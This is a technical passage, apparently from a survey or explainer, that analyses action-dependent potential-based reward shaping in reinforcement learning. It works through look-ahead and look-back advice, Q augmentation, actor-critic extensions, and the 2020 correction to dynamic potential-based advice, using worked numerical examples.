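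The two learners also behave alike, because $L$ compares the sums $Q+\Phi$, which equal the values in the table of $L'$. Unlike with state potentials, this holds even for a selection rule that depends on the absolute size of the values, as long as $L$ applies the rule to the sums.

The convergence results for ordinary Q-learning then carry over. When the Q-table of $L'$ reaches $Q^*$, the Q-table of $L$ reaches $Q^*-\Phi$, and the biased greedy policy of $L$ becomes optimal. The designer doesn't have to fade the advice out, because the learned Q-values eventually offset it.

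In this example, each of the two actions in the table above ends the episode with a reward equal to its true value. Both Q-values start at 0, so the sums start at 0.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and a greedy agent tries $a$ on its first visit. As the agent learns, the Q-value of $a$ rises to 0.5 and its sum rises to 1.0, the true value of $a$.

If the adviser had recommended $b$ instead, the greedy agent would try $b$ first, and the sum for $b$ would settle at 0.8. The sum for $a$ would still be 0, so the agent would discover that $a$ is better only by trying it in a random exploratory move. The guarantee against bad advice therefore depends on the agent exploring enough.

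The ideal potential is now $Q^*(s,a)$ instead of $V^*(s)$. If all Q-values start at zero, their sums with this potential equal $Q^*(s,a)$, so the agent acts optimally before it has learned anything.

The starting-table view also answers an objection from Harutyunyan and colleagues, who argue that the advice can lose the expert's information. Suppose an expert encourages the same action in two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, by giving it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and the agent then repeats it, the undiscounted advice is $1-1=0$. The information is lost from the reward, but the biased rule still adds 1 to the recommended action in both states, so an agent with equal Q-values takes it in both. The objection does apply to agents that receive the reward but choose actions without the bias.

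### Which next action the update must use

The proof used the biased greedy action $a^*$ as $a'$ in both the advice $\gamma\Phi(s',a')$ and the estimated future value $\gamma Q(s',a')$. The second is easy to get wrong, because standard Q-learning code takes the plain maximum of $Q(s',\cdot)$.

The next table shows the options when $s'$ is the state with true values 1.0 and 0.8 and the agent has learned the correct shaped values, 0.5 and 0.8. The last column is the value the update assigns to $s'$ before discounting.

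| Action in the advice | Action in the future value | Value assigned to $s'$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased greedy ($a$) | Biased greedy ($a$) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Plain greedy ($b$) | Plain greedy ($b$) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Biased greedy ($a$) | Plain greedy ($b$) | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |

Only the first row gives the true value of $s'$ under the best policy. The third row combines the advice for one action with the Q-value of another, and the result is higher than the value of either action.

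The second row is consistent, but it evaluates the wrong policy. Write $W(s,a) = Q(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)$. If the program uses the plain greedy action $a^\circ$ in both places, the update becomes

$$W(s,a) \leftarrow W(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma W(s',a^\circ) - W(s,a)\big], \qquad a^\circ = \arg\max_b\big[W(s',b) - \Phi(s',b)\big]$$

This update estimates the value of a policy that always picks the action with the highest value *minus* the advice. If the estimates converge, $W$ is the true value of that policy, not $Q^*$. Convergence isn't certain either, since the standard proof relies on taking the maximum of the same values the learner updates.

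Adding the potential back after training doesn't repair this. Suppose an earlier state, where the adviser recommends nothing, offers two actions. One leads to $s'$ with no immediate reward, and the other ends the episode with a reward of 0.8. With $\gamma=0.9$, going to $s'$ is worth $0.9\times1.0 = 0.9$, so it is the better choice, but the faulty update gives it a value of $0.9\times0.8 = 0.72$. Adding the potential back adds zero to both actions in the earlier state, so the agent still ends the episode there.

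*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) summarises the requirement as removing the potentials "from the final Q-values". For Q-learning, this is enough only if every update during training used the biased greedy action.

Q-learning learns about the greedy policy while the agent explores, so the action the agent takes in $s'$ is often not $a^*$. The advice it has received then doesn't telescope along its actual path. The guarantee still holds because the proof compares single updates and doesn't depend on the path. For the same reason, an agent could explore without the bias and still learn the right values, provided that its updates used $a^*$ and it tried every action often enough, but the advice wouldn't usefully steer it during training.

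Sarsa, by contrast, updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so the same $a'$ belongs in both places even when it is an exploratory move. The sum is then $W(s',a')$, as it would be for an unadvised Sarsa learner that starts with the table $Q_0+\Phi$. But Sarsa learns the value of the policy it follows, so if the agent leaves out the bias when it chooses actions, Sarsa evaluates the policy that acts against the advice.

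### How it did with human advice

One of the eight methods that Knox and Stone tested in 2010 adds a constant multiple of the human feedback model to the Q-value wherever the algorithm uses it, in choosing actions and in updating. In Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, they call this Q augmentation and note that it is equivalent to look-ahead advice if the states and actions are finite and the selection rule ignores constants. Those conditions seem stronger than necessary. With $\Phi$ equal to the multiple of the feedback model, the error in both methods is

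$$r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s',a')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)\big]$$

and both choose actions by $Q+\Phi$.

The 2010 tests used mountain car, where a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and each run lasted 500 episodes. The learner was Sarsa(λ), a form of Sarsa that also updates recently visited state-action pairs. With feedback from either of two trainers, Q augmentation collected more reward over the run than Sarsa(λ) alone.

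But the starting Q-values mattered a lot. Without feedback, Sarsa(λ) did best when they started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step has a penalty. Almost all the methods that used feedback did better when the values started at about −120. Knox and Stone found the reason by looking at the first few episodes. From an optimistic start, trying an action can only lower its Q-value. The agent tries the advised actions first, so they soon have lower values than the untried ones. From a pessimistic start, trying an advised action usually raises its value.

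The 2012 tests added cart pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Q augmentation again beat Sarsa(λ) alone, but two methods that affected only the choice of actions did better on both tasks. One of them, action biasing, adds the weighted feedback when the agent chooses an action but does not change the update. Knox and Stone concluded that influencing the choice of actions is better than interfering with how the agent learns values.

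The comparison isn't quite clean, because every method except Q augmentation reduced the weight of the feedback after each episode. Fading may account for some of the difference. Unlike look-ahead advice, action biasing needs its feedback to fade, because its Q-values approach the true ones and a permanent bias of 0.5 towards the wrong action could keep the agent choosing it forever.

### When the bias no longer matches the Q-values

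The biased greedy policy works because it adds back exactly the potential that is missing from the learned Q-values. Wiewiora and colleagues therefore require the potential to be stable and deterministic.

In the running example, the trained agent has Q-values of 0.5 and 0.8. If the designer withdraws the advice by setting the potential to zero, the agent compares these values directly and switches to the worse action. It will recover only if it tries $a$ again often enough to correct its Q-value. Copying the trained Q-table to another program without the potential causes the same error.

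When a potential changes during learning, the correct bias is its current value, not its starting value. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) proved this, contradicting an earlier claim about advice learned from arbitrary rewards.

Random advice causes a similar problem. Fresh random potentials on states did no lasting harm in Devlin and Kudenko's maze because every action in a state received the same offset. But suppose the advice for $a$ is 0 or 0.6 with equal probability, drawn anew on each visit, and the advice for $b$ is always 0. With a small learning rate, the Q-value of $a$ settles near $1.0-0.3 = 0.7$, the true value minus the average advice. The biased rule adds the current draw, so the sum for $a$ is 0.7 on half the visits and 1.3 on the other half. When it is 0.7, the agent prefers $b$, whose sum is 0.8.

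A deterministic potential can still look random to the learner. Large tasks have too many states for a table with an entry for each, so the learner uses an approximator that treats similar states alike. Wiewiora and colleagues warn that if the potential distinguishes states that the approximator does not, the advice looks unpredictable to the learner, which may end up with a suboptimal policy.

Suppose the approximator has one entry per action, shared by two states, $x$ and $y$. In both states, $a$ is worth 1.0 and $b$ is worth 0.8. The adviser gives $a$ a potential of 0.6 in $x$ and recommends nothing in $y$. If the agent updates the shared entry for $a$ equally often from both states, the entry settles at 0.7, the average of 0.4 for $x$ and 1.0 for $y$. In $x$, adding the potential gives $a$ a total of 1.3, so the agent correctly chooses $a$. In $y$, the total is 0.7, so the agent takes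 $b$. Correct advice in $x$ has therefore made the agent choose worse in $y$. An agent that follows the advice will also try $a$ more often in $x$ than in $y$, which pulls the shared entry further down, towards 0.4.

A designer can avoid this by computing the potential from the same coarse description of the state that the approximator uses. In this example, $x$ and $y$ would then share one potential for $a$, so the bias would equal what the shared entry had lost. However, the adviser could no longer treat the two states differently. Knox and Stone's cart-pole test may have had such a mismatch, since their feedback model predicted approval from the nearest recorded examples while the Q-values came from a smooth linear model. Q augmentation still helped there, so a mismatch doesn't always ruin the result, but the proof no longer applies.

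## When does look-back advice work better, and does either suit policy-gradient learners?

Look-back advice, the other method that Wiewiora and colleagues proposed in 2003, doesn't need the biased greedy policy. Its shaping reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$F_t = \Phi(s_t,a_t) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The agent receives an action's potential as extra reward when it takes the action, and $1/\gamma$ times that potential is subtracted from its reward one step later. The factor $1/\gamma$ offsets discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that receives 0.9 now loses 1.0 on the next step, which is worth 0.9 now. Nothing is subtracted on the first step of an episode.

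### Why the agent can choose greedily

Starting from step $t$, the discounted shaping rewards telescope to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\gamma^k F_{t+k} = \gamma^n\Phi(s_{t+n},a_{t+n}) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The boundary term fades as before, which leaves only the repayment for the previous action. Averaging over the ways the agent can have arrived in $s$ gives

$$Q^\pi_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{\gamma}E_\pi\big[\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) \mid s_t = s\big]$$

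The shift does not depend on $a$. An appendix to *RUDDER* (2018), which presents a method for spreading a delayed reward over earlier steps, explains why. The policy chooses $a$ based only on $s$, so once $s$ is known, $a$ gives no further information about how the agent reached $s$.

For example, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ reaches a state half the time after an action with potential 1 and half the time after an action with potential 0. In that state, actions worth 1.0 and 0.8 both lose about 0.56, leaving 0.44 and 0.24. The better action still has the higher value, so plain greedy choice works.

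The argument holds only if the data for every action in a state come from the same mix of arrivals. Suppose an old policy always entered the state after an action with potential 1 and then took $a$, while the current policy enters after an action with potential 0 and takes $b$. An agent that learns from both policies' data subtracts 1.11 from the value of $a$ and nothing from the value of $b$. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa avoid this mixture because they learn only from what the current policy does. The policy still changes during training, so some entries can keep an old shift for a while, as they can with a dynamic potential.

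Look-back advice also works better with noisy potentials. If the program stores the potential it added to the reward and subtracts the same number on the next step, the two cancel on every trajectory, even if the potential is random. The noise makes the rewards more variable, but it doesn't enter the rule for choosing actions. Under look-ahead advice, a single noisy value can change the agent's choice. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) uses look-back advice for this reason. Its potential measures how well an agent's behaviour matches written instructions, and it keeps changing during training.

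### A reward that depends on two steps

The derivation above is about expected returns. The 2003 paper did not prove that an agent learning with look-back advice converges to an optimal policy. Huang and colleagues title an appendix proof "convergence guarantee" and restrict it to on-policy algorithms, but it repeats the calculation of expected returns and doesn't show that the learner's estimates approach them.

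One-step Sarsa, which Wiewiora and colleagues used in their experiment, relies on the Bellman equation, which need not hold under look-back advice. The look-back reward depends on two successive state-action pairs, a property that *RUDDER* calls second-order Markov. According to that paper's appendix, the best way to spread out a delayed reward is to give the agent the difference between successive Q-values. This has the form of undiscounted look-back advice with the Q-values as potentials, except that it replaces the original reward instead of adding to it. The appendix shows that such a reward generally violates the Markov assumption, so "the Bellman equation does not hold".

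A two-step task shows the problem. In the first state, action $a$ gives a reward of 1.0 and action $b$ gives 0.8. Both lead to the same second state, where the only action gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The adviser wrongly recommends $b$ by giving it a potential of 0.5, and every other potential is 0. There is no discounting.

| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | 1.0 | 0.8 |
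| Advice on taking the action | 0 | +0.5 |
| Repayment in the second state | 0 | −0.5 |
| Actual shaped return | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One-step Sarsa estimate, with both actions equally common | 0.75 | 1.05 |

The table has only one entry for the second state, which averages the deductions for earlier advice over all visits. If the agent takes both actions equally often, the entry settles at −0.25. Sarsa uses this entry to value both actions, so $a$ loses 0.25 for advice it never received, and $b$ loses only half of what it gained.

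Further training doesn't fix this. As the agent comes to prefer $b$, the entry for the second state falls to −0.5, which lowers both estimates equally. Sarsa's estimates end up at 0.8 for $b$ and 0.5 for $a$, so the agent keeps choosing the worse action. This rules out a general proof that one-step Sarsa with look-back advice finds an optimal policy.

In general, write $\bar\Phi(s')$ for the average potential of the pairs from which the agent enters $s'$. If its estimates converge under a fixed policy, one-step Sarsa behaves as though each step carried an extra reward of

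$$\Phi(s,a) - E\big[\bar\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

This is zero if the agent can enter each state from only one state-action pair, because the average repayment then equals the actual one. It would also be zero if the state included the previous state and action, but the table would then be much larger.

An agent could instead learn from complete returns, without using its estimate for the next state. Each action's return would then include both the advice for that action and the later subtraction that cancels it, so the advice would no longer encourage the agent to take the action. Look-back advice influences a learner only while the learner's estimate for the next state does not fully reflect that subtraction. If several actions lead to the same next state, the estimate may never fully reflect it.

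### The 2003 gridworld

Wiewiora and colleagues compared the two methods on a 10 by 10 grid, in which a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The agent used one-step Sarsa with a learning rate of 0.02. They tried three kinds of potential with each method:

- State-value advice gives each state its expected return, the same for every action.
- Advantage advice gives each action the difference between its Q-value and the value of the state, so the best action gets 0 and the others get negative numbers.
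- Combined advice adds the two, which gives the Q-value itself.

A simpler task shows how the methods treat each kind. In a long row of states, each step gives a reward of -1, moves never fail and there is no discounting. A step away from the goal wastes two moves, so it is worth 2 less than a step towards the goal. The next table gives the preference for the correct step under each method, at the start and after training. For look-ahead advice, Q-value and potential are added for each step, and the preference is the difference between the two totals. All Q-values start at 0, and the trained agent nearly always moves towards the goal. The numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured on the 2003 grid.

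| Advice | Look-ahead, start | Look-ahead, trained | Look-back, start | Look-back, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Combined | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Look-ahead advice is the better fit when the advice gives only state values, in which case it is ordinary potential-based shaping. A step towards the goal raises the potential by 1 and a step away lowers it by 1, so the shaping reward distinguishes the two moves immediately. Under look-back advice, both moves earn the same shaping reward, because it depends on where the agent is and where it came from. The penalty for a wrong step arrives one step later, in a state that the agent usually enters from the other side. The learned value for that state averages over all arrivals, most of them correct, so the penalty has little effect on one-step Sarsa. If the agent starts to go the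 wrong way often, the average shifts to reflect some of the penalty.

Look-back advice works better than look-ahead advice when the advice is an advantage. Look-ahead advice is equivalent to starting the table at 0 for the correct step and −2 for the wrong one. Ten steps from the goal the true values are −10 and −12, so the entry for the correct step soon falls below −2 and the agent switches to the wrong step. Knox and Stone had the same problem with optimistic starting values when they used human feedback. Look-back advice subtracts 2 from the reward every time the agent takes the wrong step, and one-step Sarsa mostly fails to add it back. The preference for the correct step therefore grows to 4, double its true size. This helps when the advice is right, but wrong advice would persist in the same way.

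Combined advice with look-ahead gives the agent the correct table before it has learned anything, while a look-back agent has to learn the advice from its rewards. The low learning rate in the 2003 experiment makes a good starting table more useful. Each update closes 2% of the gap between an entry and its target, so after 50 updates the entry retains 36% of its starting value.

### Policies without a greedy step

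Q-learning and Sarsa derive their policy from a table of values. A policy-gradient method instead adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The method has no greedy step where a designer could add the potential back.

Policy-gradient methods can learn a policy that chooses actions at random. This helps when an agent can't tell two states apart. If it must go right in one and up in the other, an agent that chooses randomly between the two moves will eventually get through both states, but one that always makes the same move will get stuck in one of them.

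A potential on states causes no trouble for policy-gradient learners, since it shifts the returns of random and fixed policies equally. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) also extended Wiewiora's starting-table result to soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its policy random as well as for doing the task. Potentials on actions are harder to use, because adding the potential to the Q-values and taking the action with the highest sum gives a fixed choice, which may not be the best policy for such an agent.

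The basic policy-gradient formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J = E\big[G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. Each update makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, waits until the end of the episode and uses the actual return. Look-ahead advice changes that return by $-\Phi(s_t,a_t)$ plus a boundary term, which pushes the policy away from recommended actions. Adding the difference back removes the error, but it also removes the advice. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the result is identical to REINFORCE without advice.

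They therefore turned to actor-critic methods, which learn two things at once. The critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state, and the actor is the policy. With look-ahead advice, the critic learns from the error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\big[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The actor learns from $\delta_t + \Phi(s_t,a_t)$, but the critic's update doesn't include the correction $\Phi(s_t,a_t)$. The correction doesn't cancel the advice completely, because $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ remains, and the critic takes time to learn the offset that balances it on average.

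However, the potential of the action just taken, $a_t$, cancels out of the actor's signal. A recommendation for $a_t$ therefore encourages the previous action, which led to a state where the agent took good advice, but does not directly encourage $a_t$. In tabular learning, the biased greedy policy provided that direct encouragement, but this algorithm has nothing to replace it.

With look-back advice, the actor's signal contains $+\Phi(s_t,a_t)$, so a recommended action becomes more likely straight away. Xiao and colleagues prove that adding the average repayment back would make no difference to the expected update. That average is a function $f(s)$ of the state alone, and

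$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,f(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s) = f(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

### What the actor-critic theorem covers

The main theorem in the 2019 paper shows that wherever training converges, the gradient of the original task's return is at most a constant times the critic's error. If the critic is accurate, no small change to the policy would improve the original return much. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best policy overall, which is normal for policy-gradient methods. It assumes a critic that is linear in fixed features and learns much faster than the actor.

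Xiao and colleagues write out the proof for look-ahead advice and say that the look-back proof "follows similarly", but in general it doesn't, because the actor also relies on a one-step estimate. In the two-step task above, suppose the potential of $b$ is 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the actor chooses both actions equally often, the critic correctly learns a value of −0.1 for the second state. The actor's estimates are then $1.0-0.1=0.9$ for $a$ and $0.8+0.2-0.1=0.9$ for $b$. They favour neither action, although $a$ is still better by 0.2 in the original task. The estimates are also equal for any other mix of the two actions, so the actor can settle on any mix even with a perfect critic.

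The proof works for look-ahead advice because all future shaping rewards depend on the next state and action, which the critic can account for. With look-back advice, part of the future shaping reward depends on what the agent did before it reached the current state.

### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues compared an actor-critic learner without advice to learners that used a state potential, look-ahead advice or look-back advice. In the first task, the agent had to jump over a puddle in a 10 by 10 grid. Jumps succeeded 20% of the time in the main test. Two cells beside the goal looked identical to the agent, so the best policy was random there. The reward was −0.05 for each action and 1,000 for reaching the goal. The state potential was higher on the far side of the puddle. The action potential favoured moves that brought the agent closer to the goal, and its average over actions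 matched the state potential.

With look-back advice, the agent converged on reaching the goal after about 25 episodes, compared to 125 without advice. With the state potential, it converged slightly faster than with no shaping. With look-ahead advice, rewards rose quickly in the first few episodes but then more slowly, and the agent needed about as many episodes to converge as it did without advice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that poor estimates of the next action made look-ahead advice misleading later in training. Another reason may be that look-ahead advice lacked a push on the current action.

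The second task was a version of mountain car with continuous states and actions. The agent chose a force between −1 and 1, received a penalty equal to the square of that force on each step, and received a reward of 100 for reaching the top. Because applying no force brought no penalty, many learners ended up staying still at the bottom of the valley. The state potential was the car's horizontal position plus a constant. The action potential was 1 for pushing in the direction the car was already moving and 0 otherwise. Neural networks represented the actor and the critic.

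| Shaping | Runs that learned to reach the goal, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| State potential | 2 |
| Look-ahead advice | 4 |
| Look-back advice | 10 |

The state potential did poorly partly because it was based on position, which discourages the car from first backing away from the goal, as it must to gain momentum. The comparison between look-ahead and look-back advice is fairer, because both used the same potential. Even with only ten runs each, a split as lopsided as 4 and 10 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if the methods were equally reliable.

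Both tasks used good advice, though, so a leftover bonus for recommended actions, which look-back advice can produce in one-step learners, would have helped the agent. Tests with bad advice would have shown whether the agent eventually overrules it.

*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 extension of this work, bases its single-agent method on the distinction between uniform advice and nonuniform advice, which favours some actions over others. For nonuniform advice, the single-agent experiments use only the look-back version because it doesn't need an estimate of the next action. Their results repeat the 2019 figures, and the 2019 mountain car task already had continuous actions, so the main additions are a common framework and an extension to several agents. The multi-agent tests combine look-back advice with an algorithm that learns from stored transitions. Those transitions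 can mix data from old and new policies in a way that the look-back derivation rules out.

Huang and colleagues tested language rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Their learner combined PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In one room, every run succeeded both without language rewards and with a simulated adviser that rewarded only exact matches to the instructions. When the adviser also gave smaller rewards for partial matches, 70% of runs succeeded. When it also ignored the order of the instructions, no runs succeeded.

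The paper describes its language reward as look-back shaping, but its settings clip that reward to between 0 and 1. The clipping would remove the negative rewards that offset earlier bonuses. The failures are therefore better evidence about the danger of plain bonuses than about look-back advice.

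## Can any reward function be turned into safe advice?

Potentials are awkward to write down. An expert watching an agent in a maze can easily choose a number to reward moving right. Look-ahead advice, however, needs a potential whose discounted change produces that number on every step, and finding one requires knowing where each action leads. To spare the expert this work, Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) in 2015. The designer supplies any reward function, and the algorithm learns a potential whose shaping reward matches it on average. They claimed that DPBA leaves the best policy unchanged.

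Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 that the claim is wrong, because DPBA can make an agent settle on a worse policy. Anna Harutyunyan, the first author of the 2015 paper, co-wrote the correction. In hindsight, the aim itself was suspicious. Adding an arbitrary reward can change the best policy, so a shaping reward that reproduces that reward should be able to change it too.

### Learning a potential from a reward

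Write $R^\dagger(s,a)$ for the expert's reward. A DPBA agent keeps its usual Q-table and a second table, $\Phi(s,a)$, which starts at zero. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the task reward $r$, arrives in $s'$ and picks $a'$ as its next action. It then does the following:

1. It updates the second table, using *minus* the expert's reward as the reward to learn from:
$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \Phi(s,a) + \beta\big[-R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)\big]$$
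2. It computes the shaping reward $f = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$, where $\Phi(s,a)$ is the value from before the update.
3. It updates the Q-table by Sarsa, with $r+f$ as the reward.
4. It takes $a'$, which it chose by looking at the Q-table alone.

The second table is a value function for a task whose only reward is $-R^\dagger$. Once it is accurate for the agent's policy $\pi$, it satisfies the Bellman equation

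$$\Phi^\pi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma E\big[\Phi^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

and moving two terms across gives

$$\gamma E\big[\Phi^\pi(s',a')\big] - \Phi^\pi(s,a) = R^\dagger(s,a)$$

The left side is the average shaping reward for taking $a$ in $s$, so on average the agent receives exactly the reward the expert specified. The negation in step 1 makes the sign correct.

The shaping reward on a single transition can differ from the average. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the next pair has a potential of −2 or −4 with equal probability, the shaping reward is 0.9 above or below the expert's reward. The match also takes time to develop. While the table is still zero everywhere, the shaping reward is zero regardless of the expert's reward for the action.

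$\Phi^\pi$ depends on the policy, which changes as the agent learns. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore require the Q-table to learn much more slowly than $\Phi$, with the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of their learning rates shrinking to zero, so that $\Phi$ can track $\Phi^\pi$. In their experiments, $\beta$ was constant, while $\alpha$ started at 0.05 and was multiplied by 0.999 each time it was updated. This satisfies the ratio condition, but the values of $\alpha$ sum to only 50. The standard convergence theorems require an infinite sum, so the convergence argument doesn't strictly cover the reported runs.

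### The 2015 experiments

The first test was a simplified version of the bicycle problem. An agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal and a limit of 10,000 steps. The expert's reward was 1 for every move right or down. The learners used Sarsa with $\gamma = 0.99$ and made 10% of their moves at random. Harutyunyan and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

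An agent that added the expert's reward to the task reward got worse with time, as it learned to collect the bonus forever without finishing. The DPBA agent had the same advice and learned much faster than an agent with none. Harutyunyan and colleagues left out a static potential equal to $x+y$, the agent's progress across the grid. They note that this potential does better at the start because it doesn't have to be learned, but that it relies on knowledge about states instead of actions.

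The second test was cart pole, with a success threshold of 10,000 steps. The expert's reward was 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of each run, both with each method's best discount factor and with a discount factor of 0.8 for all methods.

| Method | Best discount factor | Steps with best factor | Steps with 0.8 |
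| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Expert reward added directly | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Static action potential equal to the expert reward | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| State potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

DPBA came first in both columns. But cart pole is an easy test of policy invariance, because an agent that keeps the episode going to collect bonuses is also doing the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues make this point about the direct bonus, which did far better here than in the grid.

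With the discount factor of 0.4, a reward five steps away counts for about 1% of its value, so the penalty for dropping the pole hardly affects the agent until the last moment. Such an agent mostly follows the expert's rule, which is a good one in cart pole.

### Which potential the agent has to add back

Whenever the potential depends on actions, an agent must add it to its Q-values before comparing them to recover the true ranking of actions. DPBA uses such a potential but chooses actions from the Q-table alone. The 2015 paper justifies this with a short derivation whose last step is wrong.

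The derivation adds up the discounted shaping rewards from time 0. They telescope, which leaves

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi_0(s,a)$$

where $\Phi_0$ is the table at the start of training. The paper then concludes that in every state the agent should choose the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \Phi_0(s,a)$. Since $\Phi_0$ is zero everywhere, there would be nothing to add, and plain greedy choice would be safe.

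As Behboudian and colleagues point out, the equation is valid only for the first state-action pair the agent ever visits. An agent that reaches $s$ at a later time $t$ has to compare the returns from $t$ onwards. The sum then begins at $t$, and the term that survives is the potential at that time:

$$Q^\pi_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

The correct rule is therefore to maximise $Q(s,a) + \Phi_t(s,a)$, using the current table. The original derivation in effect used "time 0" to mean both the start of the return and the start of training. This error would be harmless if the dynamic potential depended only on the state, because $\Phi_t(s)$ is the same for every action.

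In the smallest example, a task lasts one step and gives a reward of 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. A mistaken expert gives a reward of 2 for the bad action. There is no next state, so $\Phi$ for the bad action tends to −2, and its shaping reward tends to $0-(-2) = 2$.

| | Good action | Bad action | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | 1 | 0 | Good |
| Expert reward | 0 | 2 | Bad |
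| $\Phi_t$ after learning | 0 | −2 | |
| Shaped value | 1 | 2 | Bad |
| Shaped value plus $\Phi_0$ (the 2015 rule) | 1 | 2 | Bad |
| Shaped value plus $\Phi_t$ | 1 | 0 | Good |

Under the 2015 rule, more training makes things worse, because accurately learned shaped values lead the agent to pick the bad action.

The shaped values in the table, 1 and 2, are also what the agent would learn if the designer had just added the expert's reward to the task reward. In general, once $\Phi$ has converged, DPBA with plain greedy choice gives the agent the same values as adding the expert's reward directly. DPBA learns $\Phi$ from $-R^\dagger$, so $-\Phi^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of expert rewards under policy $\pi$, and subtracting $\Phi^\pi$ from $Q^\pi$ adds that sum to the task value.

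That makes the 2015 grid result look odd, because the direct bonus failed there and DPBA succeeded. The expert's reward applied in every state, so an agent could stand at the right-hand wall and push right forever, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Walking to the goal takes about 40 steps and earns only about 33 in discounted bonuses. Unless the goal reward is large, the shaped values for both agents are higher for staying at the wall than for walking to the goal. The goal reward was only 1 when Behboudian and colleagues repeated the experiment, and DPBA again learned faster than plain Sarsa. The most likely explanation is that DPBA's shaping rewards start at zero and grow slowly, so 100 episodes may not have been enough for the agent to learn to stay at the wall. In any case, the speed-up in this grid isn't evidence of policy invariance.

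### What the correction does to learning speed

The 2015 experiments used only helpful advice, so nobody noticed the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tested harmful advice on a 2 by 2 grid where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and all other moves gave 0. Their bad expert gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. The agents used Sarsa with $\gamma = 0.3$, and each curve was an average of 50 runs.

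The DPBA agent never settled on the shortest route. Raising the initial share of random moves from 10% to 30% or 50% didn't help, so too little exploration wasn't the cause. The corrected agent, which added $\Phi_t$ when it chose actions, found the shortest route.

They then reversed the advice, so that the expert rewarded each move towards the goal. Surprisingly, the corrected agent now learned more slowly than an agent without advice.

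To see why, write $W = Q + \Phi$ for the sum that the corrected agent uses to choose actions. Adding the updates of the two tables gives, unless the agent immediately repeats the same action in the same state,

$$W(s,a) \leftarrow W(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma W(s',a') - W(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\delta^\Phi$$

where $\delta^\Phi$ is the bracket in the update of $\Phi$. Everything before the last term is ordinary Sarsa without advice. The advice reaches the agent's decisions only through $\beta\,\delta^\Phi$, and at the start of training $\delta^\Phi = -R^\dagger(s,a)$. An expert reward of 2 for an action therefore begins by pushing the agent *away* from that action. Later, when $\Phi$ has settled, the term averages zero and the advice has no effect at all.

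The one-step task shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the expert now gives 2 to the good action, and both learning rates are 0.5.

| Times the agent has tried the good action | Q-value | $\Phi$ | Sum | Value without advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.875 | −1.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The bad action has a sum of 0 throughout. Without advice, a greedy agent would prefer the good action after trying it once. The corrected DPBA agent tries it once, sees a sum of −0.5 and switches to the bad action. It returns to the good action only after trying it twice more by chance.

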